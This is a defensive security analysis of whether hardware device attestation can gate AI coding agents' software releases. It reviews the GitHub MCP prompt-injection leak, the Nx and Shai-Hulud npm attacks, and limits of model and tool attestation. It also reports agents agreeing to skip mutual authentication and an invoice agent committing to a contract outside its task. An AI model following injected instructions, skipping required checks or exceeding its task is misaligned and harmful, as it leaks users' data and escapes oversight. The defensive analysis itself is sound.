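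The condition can cover more if a server tests it. Keylime's *Attestation Security* gives the example of a key broker that releases the keys for an encrypted data store once Keylime has verified the system that holds the store. Ganesan's cloud agents also receive their keys only after the environment's measurements match the expected ones. But a broker needs a connection, and it can't take back a key it has released. The publish gate avoids the second problem because it never releases the registry credential.

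### Renewal when a risky action arrives

In an eight-hour job with two publish requests, the agent needs new evidence only twice. If each check succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.995², or about 1 per cent, compared with 38 per cent if the agent renews its evidence every five minutes.

Requesting evidence only for risky actions doesn't remove the limits of each source. For a Mac, the gate can't obtain a new Apple attestation for a release if the last one was less than a week ago. It can instead request a signature from the hardware-bound key and a new report from the management service to combine with the most recent attestation. A company that publishes rarely could save its weekly attestation for a release, but an update in the same week might then go unchecked.

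When the laptop is checked only on demand, faults also go unnoticed until a release is due. If its attestation program stopped working at ten in the morning, the developer wouldn't find out until four in the afternoon, when the agent asked to publish. An hourly background check would reveal the fault while there was still time to restart the laptop or install a patch. If that check failed, the system could warn the developer without interrupting the agent. The gate would still require new evidence before the upload.

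## What a passed device check says about the agent

Suppose the gate has just obtained new evidence for a release and every condition in the publish policy holds. Defenders of device binding say this removes a large risk, that a thief will copy a credential and use it from another machine. Critics reply that an agent misled by something it has read still passes every check, because it sends its request from the right laptop with the right key.

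The defenders can point to the wide use of copyable credentials. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to tools. It found that 53 per cent relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. The critics, however, can point to attacks in which nobody stole anything before the agent acted.

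The assessments below cover three documented cases from 2025 and 2026. They assume that the affected services accepted requests only through a gate that checked the device and its hardware-bound key, without requiring a person's approval. Like Ganesan's ratings of the same cases, they are judgments based on incident reports. Nobody has replayed the attacks against such a gate.

### The GitHub injection

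The case in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) was a demonstration by security researchers. They set up a public code repository and several private ones under one GitHub account, then connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to the account through GitHub's MCP server. They filed an issue (a bug report that anyone can submit) in the public repository and included instructions for an agent. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it followed those instructions, fetched private data and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. The data included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

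A device check would not have stopped the attack through GitHub's MCP server, because nobody had tampered with the computer, the model or the tools. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could read the private data because the server uses the user's account. Invariant Labs considers the flaw architectural, meaning GitHub can't fix it by patching the server.

A user could have stopped the leak, because Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default. But DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow". Ganesan rates the case "contained" because a mandate could limit the agent to named repositories, but a company could impose that limit without secure hardware.

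### The Nx theft

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. The August 2025 attack on it had three stages, and a device gate would have affected each differently.

On 26 August, attackers published malicious versions of Nx packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. According to *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, the attackers had stolen the project's publishing token by exploiting a flaw in its automated workflows. They used the token outside the release pipeline, so the packages lacked the provenance signature that the pipeline adds. But npm lets people install unsigned packages, and these remained available for four hours.

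A device gate would have blocked these uploads, because they didn't come from an approved machine. But the attackers had stolen the token by making the publish workflow run their own script, so they could have tried to publish from the build machine itself. That machine was genuine and running its usual workflow, so it might well have passed. Nx has since replaced the token with trusted publishing, under which npm accepts uploads from a particular pipeline. To address an attacker inside the pipeline, it also requires a person to approve each release.

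In the second stage, a script ran on the computers of people who installed the packages. It searched each computer for credentials, tried to use any AI tools it found to help, and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository through the developer's own GitHub command-line program. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct secrets. Its summary attributes them to 1,079 developer systems, but its detailed analysis counts 1,079 repositories with at least one secret, so the number of systems is an inference. About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked them.

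The gate wouldn't have stopped this upload, which came from the developers' own machines under their own accounts. The script didn't need to change any boot file, so a TPM quote would probably have passed afterwards. Ganesan rates the theft "blocked" because hardware-bound keys would have left less to steal. That rating assumes every service had replaced its copyable secrets. The thieves also took keys for AWS and OpenAI, which a company would still have lost if it had moved only its GitHub and npm credentials into hardware.

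On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, exposing another 82,901 secrets. GitGuardian thinks they very likely did all of this through GitHub's API. If they worked from their own machines, a device gate would have blocked them, because the copied tokens would not have worked without the victims' hardware. This stage exposed about 35 times as many secrets as the one before, so it strongly supports the case for device gates.

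### The Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025, a worm, malware that spreads by itself, began infecting npm packages. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages, and Kaspersky's Securelist reported more than 500. The worm ran when a developer installed an infected package. According to Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, it used a stolen npm token to log in as that developer and publish infected versions of their other packages.

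The usual argument for device binding is weaker here, because the worm could publish from the machine where it found the token. A later version could also infect up to 100 of the victim's packages, and Datadog Security Labs found that it let the attacker run commands on that machine remotely. An attacker with that access may be able to use the laptop's hardware-bound key.

Ganesan rates the worm "blocked" because publishing would need a person's approval and credentials wouldn't work from other machines. The approval provides most of the protection, since the worm was already on the right machine. A device gate without approval would still have limited the worm as written, because in the company's design the laptop holds no registry token to publish with. But this protection comes from where the company keeps the credential. Someone could rewrite the worm to send publish requests to the gate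 from a laptop that passes the device check.

Wiz's *Shai-Hulud ongoing package supply chain compromise delivering data-stealing malware* links the worm to the Nx attack, based on who the victims were. If the link is right, binding the stolen GitHub tokens to hardware could have prevented some of the first infections.

Build machines are a harder case. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* describes automated GitHub workflows as central to both the Nx attack and the worm. In May 2026 a variant infected hundreds more packages. CyberScoop's *Mini Shai-Hulud returns, compromising hundreds of npm packages* reports that, inside an automated build, the variant used the pipeline's trusted identity to obtain publishing credentials. Trusted publishing alone doesn't stop malware already in the trusted pipeline, and neither would a device gate unless the build machine's evidence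 covered the packages it had just installed.

| Event | Where the attacker acted | Effect of a device gate (judgment) | Ganesan's rating of the full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub injection | User's own computer | No difference | Contained |
| Nx: malicious packages | Outside the release pipeline | Blocked, but the build machine offered another route | No separate rating |
| Nx: theft from developers | Developers' own machines | No difference to the upload; fewer secrets to steal | Blocked |
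| Nx: private repositories made public | Probably the attackers' own machines | Blocked | No separate rating |
| Shai-Hulud: spread from laptops | Infected laptops | Limited | Blocked |
| Mini Shai-Hulud: spread from pipelines | Build machines | No difference in most cases | No separate rating |

The table suggests that the important fact about an attack is where the attacker acts. Device binding can address stolen credentials if the thief has to use them on another device. The table can't show how often each kind of attack occurs, because Ganesan chose incidents that illustrate different failures.

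### Which program asked for the signature

Malware can use a hardware-bound key without copying it because, as Ganesan acknowledges, most desktop operating systems can't attest which running program requested a signature. A malicious install script that can use the key therefore gets signatures as valid as the coding agent's.

One partial remedy is a separate signing service, such as the one Culea (2026) describes for the password-manager company 1Password in *Delegated authority, running locally*. A separate app keeps the key in the TPM or Secure Enclave, and the agent has no lasting key of its own. For each request, the app uses the operating system to check who signed the calling program's code. If the expected publisher signed it, the app issues an identity token that lasts at most ten minutes. The server trusts the app because it registered the app's public key at installation, and the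 app relies on the operating system to identify who signed the agent's code.

That answer is weaker than hardware attestation, as Culea says. Another program under the same account can also read a token from memory while the token is valid. The design is a direction for the industry. Culea doesn't claim anyone has built all of it, although 1Password has released some pieces for use with Claude.

Ganesan's authenticator also checks process lineage, the record of which program started which. It signs only for the agent the runtime started and that agent's descendants. An attacker with administrator rights can defeat this check because it is only software.

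The Nx malware shows why it helps to check both the code signature and the lineage. It started AI tools already on developers' computers and told them to search for secrets. A signature check could have passed these tools because they were genuine and came from a known publisher. A lineage check would have blocked them because the malware had started them, rather than the approved runtime. GitGuardian found that the malware targeted AI tools on 366 systems, but only 95 of those systems produced the file it asked for, apparently because many of the tools refused.

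The lineage check fails when the coding agent installs an infected package, because the install script is then a descendant of the agent. If the agent and the script run on the same interpreter, their code signatures may match as well. The signing service then has no good way to tell them apart, so the agent should run installations in a separate process that can't reach the service.

Ganesan suggests studying stronger separation, with the agent running in a lightweight virtual machine (a software-created computer with its own operating system) that has its own attestation. A malicious program elsewhere on the laptop would find it harder to pose as the agent, and the verifier would need reference values for one small system image instead of everything a developer has installed. But any package the agent installs would also run inside the virtual machine. On an ordinary laptop, the main operating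 system controls the virtual machine, so malware in the main system's kernel could still interfere with the agent.

Confidential virtual machines in the cloud are meant to solve the last problem by keeping the host out. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed the major providers' services and found that every provider still controlled critical parts of the software that customers have to trust. With AMD's technology, the initial measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, so it doesn't establish which operating system booted unless the setup adds hashes of the kernel and related files. A company that moves its releases from laptops to an attested cloud server should find out what the server's attestation covers.

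### Attesting the model, tools and prompt

Identifying the program that made a request, even with certainty, doesn't show what that program was set up to do. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks the setup directly by comparing the model's name, a selected tool's code and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with the approved versions.

The simulation tested most attacks 75 times, using five wordings on five models with three repetitions. Adding these checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 0 to 100 per cent for model swaps, from 81 to 100 per cent for a tampered tool, and from 27 to 100 per cent for an altered system prompt. The replacement model did its job normally, so its behaviour would not have revealed the swap.

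The share of prompt injection attempts that the system stopped hardly changed, at about 52 per cent before and after. That figure is an average across models, two of which never resisted the injection and one of which resisted it 93 per cent of the time. In the GitHub demonstration, the model, tools and system prompt would all have matched their approved versions, so this kind of attestation would have made no more difference than a device check.

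It would help the publish gate in other cases, such as when someone replaces the approved agent with a cheaper model or removes a safety instruction. The released software relies on a report from the machine that hosts the agent, so a compromised host can falsify it. Device attestation could make the report more believable, provided the hardware-backed evidence also covers the program that writes it. The check may also need to cover more items. CyberScoop reports that Mini Shai-Hulud hid backdoors in the settings files of coding tools, including Claude's, where they survived the removal of the infected package. A check of the model, one tool and the prompt would miss such a change.

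The checks have to run outside the model because an agent may agree to skip them. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other, but in one run they agreed to authenticate in only one direction, which violated their policy. An attacker might also be able to persuade an agent to skip a check.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a broader attempt to record what an agent ran and did. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes it as an open specification from OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation announced it would provide neutral governance. A TRACE record links the runtime environment and the software to the policies in force, the classes of data involved and the tools the agent used. The record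 builds on the same IETF attestation roles as the publish gate and is signed by hardware. It can then be anchored in a transparency ledger, a log designed to expose later changes.

For a release, such a record could show that the approved agent built the archive under the approved policy. If the agent had leaked private data in the process, the record could help an investigator establish which tools it had used, but it wouldn't show whether the user wanted them used for that purpose. OPAQUE's chief executive says that TRACE makes it possible to control what agents may do and prove what they did. The claim about proof is better supported than the claim about control, because a record of applied policies can't make a poor policy stricter. The reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads within ten weeks, which shows interest but is weak evidence of use in production.

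Kurtz and Krawiecka explain the limit by distinguishing an agent's substrate, the hardware and software it runs on, from its behaviour. They argue that attesting the code of a fixed, deterministic program effectively attests what it will do, whereas nobody can specify an agent's actions in advance because they emerge from its reasoning. This overstates the difference a little, since an ordinary program's actions also depend on its input. Still, a coding agent may treat a bug report as a new task, while a payroll program would normally treat the same text as data.

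### When approved tools combine

The GitHub agent had permission to read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests. Each permission was reasonable for some task, but together they let a stranger read private data. This is the composition problem, in which separately approved tools combine into a capability nobody approved. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out.

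An agent can exceed its task even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor is on the approved list and the price is within the limit, so the agent pays. This commits the company to a contract, which was never part of the agent's task. The guide warns that "a runtime credential is not task authority", and a passed device check doesn't give the agent that authority either.

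Kurtz and Krawiecka consider measuring an agent's full set of tools at startup, so that a service can confirm that the agent has those tools and no others. They present the idea as speculative, and it works only if the set stays fixed for the session. The check would show that nobody had altered a tool since its publisher signed it, but not that the tool suited the task or that two sound tools were safe together.

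Reviewing combinations of tools by hand soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, even before counting the order of use or the data involved. Invariant Labs instead proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the GitHub leak, but it would also stop a coding agent from fixing a library and then updating a plugin in a separate repository. The company would have to split that work into two sessions or write exceptions.

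A harmful request can look the same as a legitimate one. In one attack in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, a single request collects a student's private records from two university offices and joins them into a profile. A legitimate request can need the same two records, so the system allows the combination and flags it for later review. With every blocking check on, the system stopped only 32 per cent of these attempts, about the same as with them all off.

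Publishing can expose private data, because anyone can open the archive. The laptop's attestation doesn't show what the agent has read, so the gate could keep a history of the session and require a person's approval when an agent that has read both outside text and private data asks to publish. An agent that fixes bugs reads outside text all the time, so for a library with private source code the rule would apply to nearly every release. For an open-source library, it would apply only to the unusual session in which the agent had also opened private data, such as customer records or a file of keys.

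### When the hardware itself fails

Researchers have also broken hardware roots of trust, the secure components that all the other evidence depends on, and Eisoldt and colleagues cite surveys of the attacks. A company that weights hardware heavily in a trust score is therefore at the greatest risk when the hardware evidence is false.

If a hardware result should be 0 but the gate receives 1, the score is too high by the hardware weight. The laptop with results of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.7 scores 0.785 under the example weights. If its hardware result should have been 0, the correct score is 0.385, which is too low even for reading code. If the company raises the hardware weight to 0.60 and gives the other two results 0.20 each, the laptop scores 0.86 when it should score 0.26, so the heavier weight increases both the score and the error.

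A false pass also satisfies a veto condition, but it adds no points to the score that could offset late patches or an antivirus fault. The other device reports offer limited protection because their reliability depends on the hardware evidence. An approval on the developer's phone is more independent because it relies on a different device.

A flaw in one chip model can affect many laptops. The gate should record the manufacturer, model and firmware version for each hardware result so that the company can stop accepting the affected machines without blocking the rest of the fleet.
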